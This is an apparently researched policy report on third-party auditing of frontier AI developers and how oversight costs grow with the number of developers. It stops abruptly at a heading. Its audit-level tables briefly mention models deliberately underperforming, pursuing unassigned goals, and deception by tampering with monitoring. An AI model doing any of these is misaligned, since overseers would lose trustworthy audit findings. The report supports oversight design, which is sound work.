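# How independent oversight of AI development scales as the number of developers grows

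## Independent auditing of AI developers and the argument about numbers

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an independent organisation examines the developer's claims and practices against stated criteria. A developer here is any organisation or person that trains an AI model or substantially modifies one. Accountants have long checked the books of large companies, and laboratories test consumer products, but outsiders assessing AI companies have mostly had to rely on public information or on whatever the company chose to show them under a private contract. That began to change in 2026, when Illinois made annual audits compulsory from 2028 and six American companies promised the White House that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the year.

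Both arrangements concern a small number of frontier developers, the companies whose models are at or near the most capable in existence. Whether they would still work with many more developers is unclear and depends a good deal on what an audit involves.

### What an auditor examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from more than twenty organisations, gives the fullest description of the practice. It divides the work into verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP). Evaluation means measuring or describing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. An audit in the paper's sense includes both and depends on access to non-public information.

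An audit can cover a developer's models, its security and its internal decisions. An auditor might test whether a model will help a user carry out a cyberattack or pursues goals that nobody gave it, and might ask to see the model's internals and training records. The auditor also checks how well the company guards the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, because anyone who steals them has the model. Auditors can also examine who approves a release, what the safety staff reported beforehand, and how employees use models that customers have never seen. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors read governance records and interview staff, because a model can cause harm inside the company that built it without ever going on sale, which a test of the public product would miss.

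The same proposal sets out four "AI Assurance Levels" for how deep an audit goes. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies. At the highest, the auditor takes so little on trust that it can rule out significant deception by the company. The proposal places the best current practice at level 1, recommends that the leading companies reach level 2 soon, and treats levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. Higher levels tend to cost more and take longer, so an estimate of the cost of auditing twenty developers instead of six means little unless it states the level.

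Monitoring is the continuous observation of a developer's training, models or use, whereas an audit looks at one date. Developers constantly change their models and the surrounding software, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors review slow-changing areas such as governance at intervals, and again after a new release or a serious incident, while automated monitoring covers the fast-changing parts.

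A company's own tests have an advantage over both, since its staff can see everything and know the model best. But close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts, and a company that judges its own model too risky to release loses sales. There is some evidence that outsiders catch problems. Brundage and colleagues report that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. These tests were narrower than an audit of a whole company, though, and outsiders face the same measurement problem as insiders. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure.

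### Who audits, who pays and who sees the result

AI auditing is not yet a settled profession, and the states that have taken it up are approaching it differently. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a survey of this year's legislation by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, describes two companion measures in California. One has a state agency convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that audit AI developers under a government licence or other official recognition. The other creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia has only asked a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a bill.

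Illinois has no register of auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets their qualifications as part of the audit requirement. An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, if neither the payment nor its size depends on the auditor's findings.

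Audits of company accounts work in much the same way, and an auditor who displeases a client may lose the client. This danger is called capture, in which a regulator or auditor bends towards the interests of those it oversees. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. The Transparency Coalition puts more weight on reputation and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after it had approved the books of the energy company Enron. The collapse suggests that auditors have reason to protect their reputations, but that reason did not stop Andersen from approving the books.

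Within 30 days of receiving an audit report, an Illinois developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. It keeps the full report. Brundage and colleagues would also give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

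### What laws and pledges require in December 2026

Illinois is the third American state, after California and New York, to place safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement applies to a "large frontier developer", which is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

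The computing test is an absolute threshold, a fixed amount of training compute above which the rules apply. A relative threshold would move with the size of the largest training run so far. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The act doesn't list companies or cap their number, so it would automatically cover every developer that qualifies, however many there are.

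The Illinois auditor checks compliance. Each large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes, among other things, how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects unreleased weights and manages the dangers of using its own models internally. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviation and assesses the internal controls. The report does not have to include the auditor's own tests of a model.

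The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set a maximum civil penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the audit done. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The text also required each large frontier developer to pay a proportional share of the state's cost of administering the act.

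The federal commitment has the auditor examine more, but it has much less force. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company is to have internal controls that track a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and an internal team to check that those controls operate. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved. The accord creates no regulatory requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

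In December, after meeting the administration's AI task force, the companies committed to deadlines. Each of the six, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed to hire an external auditor, form its internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments cover only the signatories, which do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

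A provision pending in Massachusetts would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess the catastrophic risks of their models every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Neither Illinois nor the accord spells out such a requirement. The evaluators would test the most capable models directly, whereas an Illinois auditor checks a company against its own framework. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, describes the proposal as an attempt at the most stringent state-level safeguards in the country. The provision may well not pass, because it is in the Senate's version of an economic development bill and the House version has nothing like it. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the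 bill lapses if the two chambers do not agree by the end of the session on 5 January 2027.

California does not yet require frontier developers to hire an auditor. Its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify those disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a first step and argues that the state will need a stronger system of evaluation and assessment to support it. In Congress, *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte) has circulated as a discussion draft, which has no legal force. A federal law could still matter a great deal in Illinois, because the state act lets developers comply by meeting a federal standard instead, provided that standard requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

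In the European Union, the examiner is a public authority. The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the Illinois figure, poses such a risk, and it has no revenue test. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate these models, directly or through independent experts it appoints, to restrict their access to the market, and to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission decides when to evaluate a model. More models in scope would therefore mean more work for its own staff and experts, whereas in Illinois the extra work would go to private firms.

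### The argument about numbers

These arrangements are the beginnings of a regulatory regime, meaning the rules, the bodies that apply them and the practices of those they govern. The worry about numbers is that such a regime is stable only while there are few developers to watch.

1. More developers will reach capabilities that warrant oversight.
2. The total cost of oversight rises with their number.
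3. Money and qualified staff do not rise as fast.
4. Thinner coverage weakens compliance.
5. So a regime designed for a few developers must change or fail.

Coverage here means the share of developers in scope that someone examines in a given period. As a hypothetical example, suppose the Massachusetts provision becomes law. A developer in scope in both states would then need one Illinois audit and three Massachusetts evaluations a year, or four pieces of work. Six such developers would need 24 pieces of work a year, and twenty would need 80. If auditors double their capacity from 24 to 48 while the number of developers grows from six to twenty, they can fully examine twelve of the twenty, and coverage falls from 100% to 60%. Coverage can therefore fall even while auditing capacity grows, if the work grows faster.

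The first premise depends heavily on what "warrant" means. Brundage and colleagues observe that new developers can enter at any time, even when the set of leading companies looks stable. However, they count a system as frontier only if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Under that definition, a company that reaches today's level in 2029 may never come into scope, and the number of frontier developers could stay flat for years. If a fixed capability warrants oversight instead, such as real help with a biological weapon, then every developer that reaches it counts, however far ahead the leaders are, and the total can only grow unless developers leave the field. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, complicate the count further because a person who substantially modifies one is also a developer.

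The argument for the second premise, as it applies to cost, is that each company has its own security, staff and way of making decisions, so an auditor can carry few findings over from one to the next. Automation may make each audit cheaper. Brundage and colleagues expect some savings of this kind but hold that some costs will always remain. The premise is about total cost, and in the example above the cost per developer would have to fall by 70% for auditing twenty developers to cost the same as auditing six did before.

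Money and staff need separate treatment in the third premise. Where developers pay for their own audits, as in Illinois, each new developer that can afford one adds funding but not trained auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* put the time available to build that expertise at roughly a year and a half from the legislature's vote. A regime that relies on public staff has more difficulty securing both money and staff, unless its fee revenue grows with its workload.

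Thinner coverage could weaken compliance because a developer that doubts anyone will look has less to fear from cutting corners. It could also put competitive pressure on developers that would rather behave well. Brundage and colleagues worry that if only some companies take part in audits, the responsible ones will bear a cost that their rivals avoid. But they also say that a company that passes a rigorous audit may win government contracts and cautious customers. That would give it a reason to be audited even if legal enforcement was unlikely.

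Illinois requires an audit of every developer in scope, so on paper coverage there cannot fall below 100%. A shortage of auditors would more likely lead to shallower audits or less experienced auditors, and a count of completed audits would not show either change. The fourth premise therefore applies to a law like this only if it holds for the depth of audits as well as the number of developers audited.

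The fifth step, the conclusion, concerns regime stability, which is a regime's capacity to keep developers taking part and complying as conditions change. Many kinds of change would satisfy "change or fail". A legislature could raise its compute threshold until only six companies were left in scope, which would restore full coverage on paper but leave more developers unexamined than before. Making audits cheaper or inspecting a sample of developers each year would also count. The conclusion is worrying mainly if the number of developers can grow faster than legislators and auditors can adjust. In Illinois, the audit duty will first apply eighteen months after the governor's signature, and the companies that meet the two tests by then may not be the ones legislators had in mind in 2026.

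## How many developers there are to oversee

The first premise of the argument about numbers is that more developers will reach capabilities that warrant oversight. Most published counts are of models, so the number of developers has to be derived from them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, keeps a list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A version from about mid-2025 lists 33 publicly disclosed models from twelve organisations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together made 19 of them, and four organisations, including the oil company Aramco, made one each.

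Even this count is uncertain. Epoch AI found another 22 models that probably fall below the line but might not, and including them would bring the total to 55. Many developers don't publish how much compute they used, so Epoch AI often estimates it from a model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. When it tried this on models whose training compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An auditor with access to a company's records could settle such cases, but someone first has to decide that the company is in scope.

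### Companies, training runs and modified versions

The number of models can grow quickly while the number of developers stays the same. If six companies each train four models a year above some threshold, there will be 72 such models after three years but still only six companies. Illinois would need six audits a year, but the European Commission, which evaluates models, would have 24 new ones to consider every year.

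It is also unclear what counts as one model. After its main training run, a model usually goes through post-training, which can teach it to reason through problems or behave as an assistant. Epoch AI's list includes OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 separately, although Epoch AI thinks o1 probably builds on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. But its forecasts count the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one, because R1 is V3 with more post-training. Neither method counts the many versions that other people have made of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. Counting the people who made them could push the total well above any of these figures.

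Where the compute threshold is set matters at least as much. Raising it tenfold, from the EU's 10^25 FLOP to Illinois's 10^26, excludes most of the 33 models. Only two have estimates above the higher threshold: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate Epoch AI labels speculative. Eight others, all from OpenAI or Google, have no numerical estimate, and some of them may also exceed it. On the mid-2025 figures, the EU's test covered twelve organisations and the Illinois compute test covered between two and four.

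Legislators can also change the number of developers to oversee through revenue tests. A California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 lists the amendments that narrowed the bill. One raised the revenue threshold for a "large frontier developer" from $100 million to $500 million, and another dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The amendments also removed a proposed power for the attorney general to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department recommends changes to the legislature each year, which is presumably slower because the legislature then has to pass them.

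### Forecasts for fixed and moving thresholds

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the most detailed forecast of how these counts will grow. It uses Epoch AI's data on past models to project the total compute that developers will use for training up to 2028. It then divides this total among models of different sizes, based on how developers have divided it in the past, and counts the models above each compute threshold. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval: 103 to 306) and 81 models above 10^26 FLOP (90% interval: 45 to 148).

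These are running totals, so some growth is automatic. But Kumar and Manning also expect each year to add more models than the year before, because a fixed compute threshold at first covers only the largest training runs. As budgets rise and hardware improves, more models cross it, eventually including fairly ordinary ones. This has already happened at lower levels of compute. According to Epoch AI, developers had trained only two models with more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and in 2023 alone they released over 40.

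The forecast is very different under a relative threshold. Kumar and Manning also count the models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and their median forecast for these is steady at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, because the threshold rises about as fast as the models' training compute.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a somewhat different method. It forecasts the size of the largest training run from investment, hardware prices and run length, then fills in the smaller models using the historical spread of sizes. In the median case, the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP rises from about 10 at the start of 2026 to 30 a year later, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. It reaches Kumar and Manning's figure of about 80 roughly a year before their forecast does. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same data, so their agreement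 gives less support to either than it would if the data were separate.

Epoch AI also worked out two more extreme scenarios. The table counts a model as "near the largest run" if it uses more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | Models near the largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 61 | 3 |
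| Median | $200 billion | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 528 | 56 |

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints, investment levels off, and only one or two developers keep spending at the top level. Even then, the number of models above the fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP rises to 61, from one in February 2025. A relative threshold (last column) keeps the count low in the first two scenarios, but it would catch 56 models in a year in the aggressive scenario, where many developers can afford enormous training runs. So Kumar and Manning's steady count of 14 to 16 depends on compute staying about as concentrated as it has been.

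Neither forecast gives a number of developers, and Epoch AI lists estimating it as future work. The mid-2025 list had just under three models per organisation, and as a crude estimate, Kumar and Manning's 165 models would come from about 60 developers at that ratio. This is probably too high, because the model count is cumulative and the ratio rises as existing developers release more models. Even a considerably lower figure could be several times the number of companies that signed the White House accord.

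### Capable models that use less compute

All of these counts use compute as a stand-in for capability. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) justify this on the grounds that AI models have become more capable through ever larger training runs, and that many of the resulting capabilities can do harm as well as good. They also argue that regulators should update compute thresholds as the technology changes and combine them with other measures.

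There is now good evidence that the stand-in has weakened. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations in training. He added that public estimates of these models' training compute have typically been too high. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes post-training, which has become a large part of the work. This matters in Illinois, where later fine-tuning counts towards the threshold.

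The Illinois law may still cover Anthropic. "Most" allows for exceptions, and one model above the threshold brings a company into scope if it also meets the revenue test. A commenter replying to backslashN guesses that Anthropic's largest models did exceed 10^26. The law is more likely to miss a company that learns to train efficiently and never needs a very large run. Such a company could have plenty of revenue and a model as capable as the ones that worried legislators, but no duty to hire an auditor.

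SB 53 can also miss individual models, because another of its amendments excluded foundation models (general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) that don't meet the compute threshold. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis noted that the 10^26 threshold would miss the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, even though US government testing had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak (talk out of their safety training) than similar American models. It also warned that efficiency gains could put more capable and riskier models below the threshold.

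Kaplan's disclosure also suggests that forecasts of model counts may be too high. Epoch AI expected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but the real number may well be lower if other leading companies train as efficiently as Anthropic. A lower count would not justify less oversight, since efficient training would be the only reason the uncounted models fell below the threshold. The number of developers whose models warrant oversight could still be large and growing.

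A relative threshold has the same weakness if it uses compute. A single training run above 10^27 FLOP would raise a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run above 10^26 FLOP, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below it. The rule could therefore exclude a leading developer's models even if they were at the frontier of capability.

One alternative is to measure the models themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms as well as bigger budgets. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ a lot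 in what they can do. Companies also rarely publish their loss figures, so anyone counting developers from outside would have to persuade or compel them to disclose the numbers.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of why more developers reach a given capability over time. In their model, money buys compute, and compute buys performance:

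b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

Here i is a developer's investment in training compute, in dollars, and b is the number of operations that the money buys. The function f_h represents the price performance of hardware, or how many operations a dollar gets. The performance p is something directly measurable, such as loss, and f_a represents algorithmic efficiency, or how much performance a developer gets out of a given amount of compute. Putting the two equations together gives

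p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

where f_c is what Pilz and colleagues call compute efficiency. Hardware and algorithms both improve, so the same investment buys better performance in year t + 1 than in year t:

f_c(i) in year t + 1 > f_c(i) in year t

The investment needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls each year, so more developers can afford it, which is called the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

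If investment is fixed instead, performance rises each year. This is the performance effect, which also benefits the developers that spend the most. A large company that keeps outspending its rivals gets a better model than they do every year, however cheap last year's model has become. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will keep discovering new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

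The model also helps explain why compute has worked poorly as a measure. A legal threshold of 10^26 operations fixes b. Bigger budgets and cheaper hardware bring more developers over the threshold, but better algorithms do not, because they only raise the performance achievable with b. All three increase the number of developers who can reach a fixed level of performance. So where algorithms improve quickly, a count based on compute falls further behind a count based on capability every year.

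Where performance has a ceiling, as with programs that read handwritten digits, the leaders eventually can't improve further and others catch up. The leaders may also keep their best algorithms secret, in which case smaller developers benefit less from them. A company that releases its model's weights lets others use the model without paying to train their own. Pilz and colleagues also note that large training runs require talented researchers as well as money.

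### How fast the number could grow

The speed of the access effect depends largely on algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure, partly because models quickly reach the top score on most benchmarks and a single test cannot track them for long. To address this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built a statistical framework in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that places many benchmarks and models on a single scale. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls to a sixth each year. Epoch AI had cited estimates of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year earlier in 2025. Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has recently dominated the growth in capabilities fits better with the higher figures, at least at the leading companies.

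A simple illustration shows what such rates could do to the number of developers. Suppose that the number of actors able to spend at least x dollars on a training run is

N(x) = C × x^(-a)

where C and a are constants. A larger a means that the number falls off faster as the price goes up. If a is 0.5, for instance, a run that costs four times as much is within reach of half as many actors. Suppose also that the cost of a particular capability falls by a factor of g every year, so that after t years it is x₀ / g^t, where x₀ is the cost at the start. Substituting this into the first formula gives

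N(t) = N₀ × g^(a × t)

where N₀ is the number of actors who could afford the capability at the start. With five actors at the start, a = 0.5 and g = 6, there are about 12 after one year and 5 × 6 = 30 after two.

The sixfold figure covers only algorithms. Epoch AI projects that hardware price performance will also improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which makes g about 7.8 (6 × 1.3). The next table gives the number of actors after two years for different values of g, starting from five actors.

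| Yearly fall in cost (g) | a = 0.25 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 30 | 180 |
| 7.8 | 14 | 39 | 304 |

The answers range from 7 to 304, so this is not a forecast. The value of *a* in particular is a guess, and the answers depend heavily on it. Throughout the table, though, any fall in cost increases the number of actors who can afford the capability. That growth compounds for as long as the cost keeps falling and the formula still describes who has the money. It would have to stop eventually, because a limited number of organisations have money to spend on training AI.

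Many of the 30 actors that could afford to develop the capability would sensibly rent a model from someone else instead. The illustration also assumes that everyone benefits from the sixfold gain, but some of it probably comes from methods that the leading companies keep to themselves. On the other hand, the illustration holds budgets constant, and they have been rising.

A lack of hardware is unlikely to stop new entrants in the near term. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. It also says the top labs could take a much larger share within a few years. That would make it harder for others to get chips, even if they had the money and the methods.

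### If the frontier stays small

Oversight could cover only the developers at the frontier, rather than every developer that reaches an old capability, and the number at the frontier may stay small. Kumar and Manning's 14 to 16 models a year would come from seven or eight developers if each made two, close to the six companies in the accord.

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. To keep up, a new developer would have to raise money on that scale and then multiply the amount every year, which few can do.

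The illustration gives the same result. Suppose one developer leads and every developer's budget grows at the same rate. The number of developers within a factor c of the leader's budget is then c^a, which does not change over time. With c = 10 and a = 0.5, the number is about three. If the leader's budget grows faster than the others', the number shrinks.

This is a serious objection to the first premise, and for some purposes it succeeds. If the worst dangers come from the most capable models, the number of developers to watch for them may hardly grow. Pilz and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities will most likely appear first in models from large investors, so overseeing those investors addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

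How long that time lasts depends on budgets. Suppose again that costs fall sixfold a year, that everyone has the same algorithms and that budgets stay constant. A developer with a sixth of the leader's budget matches the leader's current model in one year, and a developer with a thirty-sixth of it takes two. Brundage and colleagues use a one-year cut-off, so everyone with less than a sixth of the leader's budget reaches the capability too late to come into scope. The access effect keeps adding developers to this group.

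Whether that is acceptable depends on the capability. In cybersecurity, the leaders' stronger models could find and fix software flaws before weaker models exploit them, so a hacking ability that was alarming last year may be manageable this year. It makes some sense there for the line to move with the frontier. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology, by contrast, could greatly favour the attacker. If so, other developers' better models would not make an older one safe. A model that can give real help with a biological weapon would be about as dangerous coming from the thirtieth developer as from the first, and arguably more so if the thirtieth has a smaller safety team.

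For capabilities like that, the first premise looks right, and raising the threshold with the frontier would only take the later developers off the list. Pilz and colleagues propose that governments use the time before a capability spreads to get large developers to share information and assess what would happen if others had the same capability. On the assumptions above, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would take a little over two and a half years to reach a capability that first appeared in December 2026. It would get there in mid-2029, about a year and a half after the Illinois audit duty takes effect.

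## How the cost of oversight grows with the number of developers

The second premise of the argument about numbers is that the total cost of oversight rises with the number of developers. Every new developer needs an audit. Somebody also has to write the standards, build the tests, look for developers who haven't come forward and check the auditors' work, but some of this work costs about the same for six developers as for a hundred.

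### The parts of the cost

A simple formula for the yearly cost of overseeing n developers is

C(n) = S + n × (A + r × R + M) + D + V

where r is the number of releases per developer that need a review each year. The table explains the other terms.

| Term | What it pays for | What happens as developers multiply |
|---|---|---|
| S | Standards, test suites and secure facilities | Stays roughly level, so the cost per developer falls |
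| A | The audit of one organisation | The total rises in proportion, or faster if newcomers are harder to audit |
| R | The review of one release | The total rises with the number of models |
| M | Continuous monitoring of one developer | The total rises in proportion, less steeply if developers can use the same software |
| D | Finding developers who do not come forward | Rises with the number of organisations that might be in scope |
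| V | Licensing and supervising the auditors | Rises with the number of auditors and reports |

The largest potential savings are in the shared costs, S. If experts spend a year building a reliable test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, every auditor can use it, and the cost per developer is S/n. This work recurs because tests go out of date as models improve. Auditors also can't share everything. Brundage and colleagues note that companies may worry about information leaking to rivals through a common auditor, so an audit firm with several clients might need a separate team for each.

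The cost of release reviews can rise even when the number of developers doesn't. If six companies go from four releases a year to eight, this part of the cost doubles. The number of public releases also understates the work, because developers have internal research models and variants for particular customers. An auditor who looks only at the flagship product may assess it correctly but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

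The cost of finding developers, D, depends on how many organisations might qualify, which is larger than n. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 22 doubtful models alongside 33 confirmed ones, and a regulator would have to pay to check the doubtful ones even if most turned out to be out of scope. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill that would set federal rules for frontier developers, would shift some of this work to developers by requiring large ones to register. The penalty for operating a frontier model without registering would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is probably more than a year's audit would cost, but it would deter only developers that expect to be caught.

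Under the same bill, the supervisor's reading could grow quickly with the number of developers. For each developer in the top size class, the Commerce Department would receive at least two assessments a year from an independent verification organisation (IVO), one compliance audit, normally four summaries of the risks from internal use, and one renewed registration. That makes eight documents per developer, or 48 for six developers and 160 for twenty. These totals exclude incident reports and the work of licensing the IVOs.

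The formula also treats all developers as alike, but they will differ. A newcomer may have poor records, so the auditor has to reconstruct information that an established company could hand over. It may use unfamiliar software and hardware, so the auditor has to adapt its tools. If the newcomer is uncooperative, the auditor has to gather more evidence directly. Auditing a developer abroad can be harder still, since export controls may restrict which foreign nationals can see certain information. On the other hand, many newcomers will be small companies with one model and a few dozen staff, and auditing them could take much less work than auditing Google. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

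### How depth sets the price

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ in how long the audit lasts, how much the auditor sees and what kinds of error the audit can rule out. The paper also gives a rough cost estimate for each level, which it describes as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the audit can still miss | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
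| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Model outputs through a programming interface, plus some internal documents | Capabilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Several months at least | Parts of the system's internals, training logs, decision records and staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
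| 3: high | Several years | All models and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Everything at level 3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor might spend three weeks testing a model and report finding no evidence that it can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That finding reveals little about the company's other models or its security. A level 2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests to see whether staff ran them as described. The auditor also tests the model without its safeguards, looks for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, and checks that it is the one customers use. These extra checks take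 more staff time for both the auditor and the company.

At level 3, the auditor follows training runs and release decisions as they happen, and uses records of computing power to look for runs the company hasn't disclosed. Level 4 is meant for cases where the company may be trying hard to cheat. Several teams with no shared dependencies check its claims, and some of them destroy samples of its hardware in testing. Brundage and colleagues envision using level 4 for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

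The depth of audits can affect the cost of oversight as much as the number of developers does. If a level 3 audit costs $3 million a year, auditing six developers at that level would cost $18 million a year. The same amount would pay for audits of about 18 developers at the lowest level 2 price, or between 30 and 60 at level 1.

The cheaper level 1 audits may also need repeating, because a finding about a particular system doesn't stay valid for long. A developer with four major releases a year might need four such audits, for a total of $1.2 million to $2.4 million. That is at least the starting price of a level 2 audit, which examines much more of the company.

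These prices are hard to check because developers usually arrange outside assessments through private contracts whose terms are rarely public. Automation could lower prices, but Brundage and colleagues add that auditors may need to spend more on computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel the savings.

### An illustration in person-years

Staff time is easier to reason about than price. Suppose each developer needs one audit and three evaluations a year, as proposed in Massachusetts, and that the audit takes 30 person-months and each evaluation takes 10. Each developer would then need 60 person-months, or 5 person-years, of work every year. Six developers would need 30 person-years, twenty would need 100, and a hundred would need 500.

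This covers only the audits and evaluations. The next table adds 20 person-years a year for shared work, such as standards and tests, and varies the effort needed for each developer after the first six. It leaves out monitoring, the search for missing developers and the supervision of auditors.

| Person-years for each developer after the sixth | 6 developers | 20 developers | 100 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
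| 2 (newcomers are simpler) | 50 | 78 | 238 |
| 5 (newcomers are the same) | 50 | 120 | 520 |
| 7 (newcomers are harder) | 50 | 148 | 708 |

In the middle row, the work per developer falls from 8.3 person-years to 5.2 as the number of developers grows from six to a hundred. It falls only because the shared work is spread over more developers, so it can never go below 5 person-years. The total work still rises more than tenfold. Even if each added developer takes only 2 person-years, overseeing a hundred takes nearly five times as much work as overseeing six.

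So the second premise holds in every row, although how steeply the cost rises depends largely on the new developers. The total cost would stay flat as the number of developers grew only if auditors used a much cheaper method or did much shallower audits.

If a person-year costs $300,000, including overheads, 5 person-years cost $1.5 million, which is in line with the estimate of $1 million or more for level 2. The audits and evaluations alone would cost $9 million a year for six developers, $30 million for twenty and $150 million for a hundred.

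### What governments spend now

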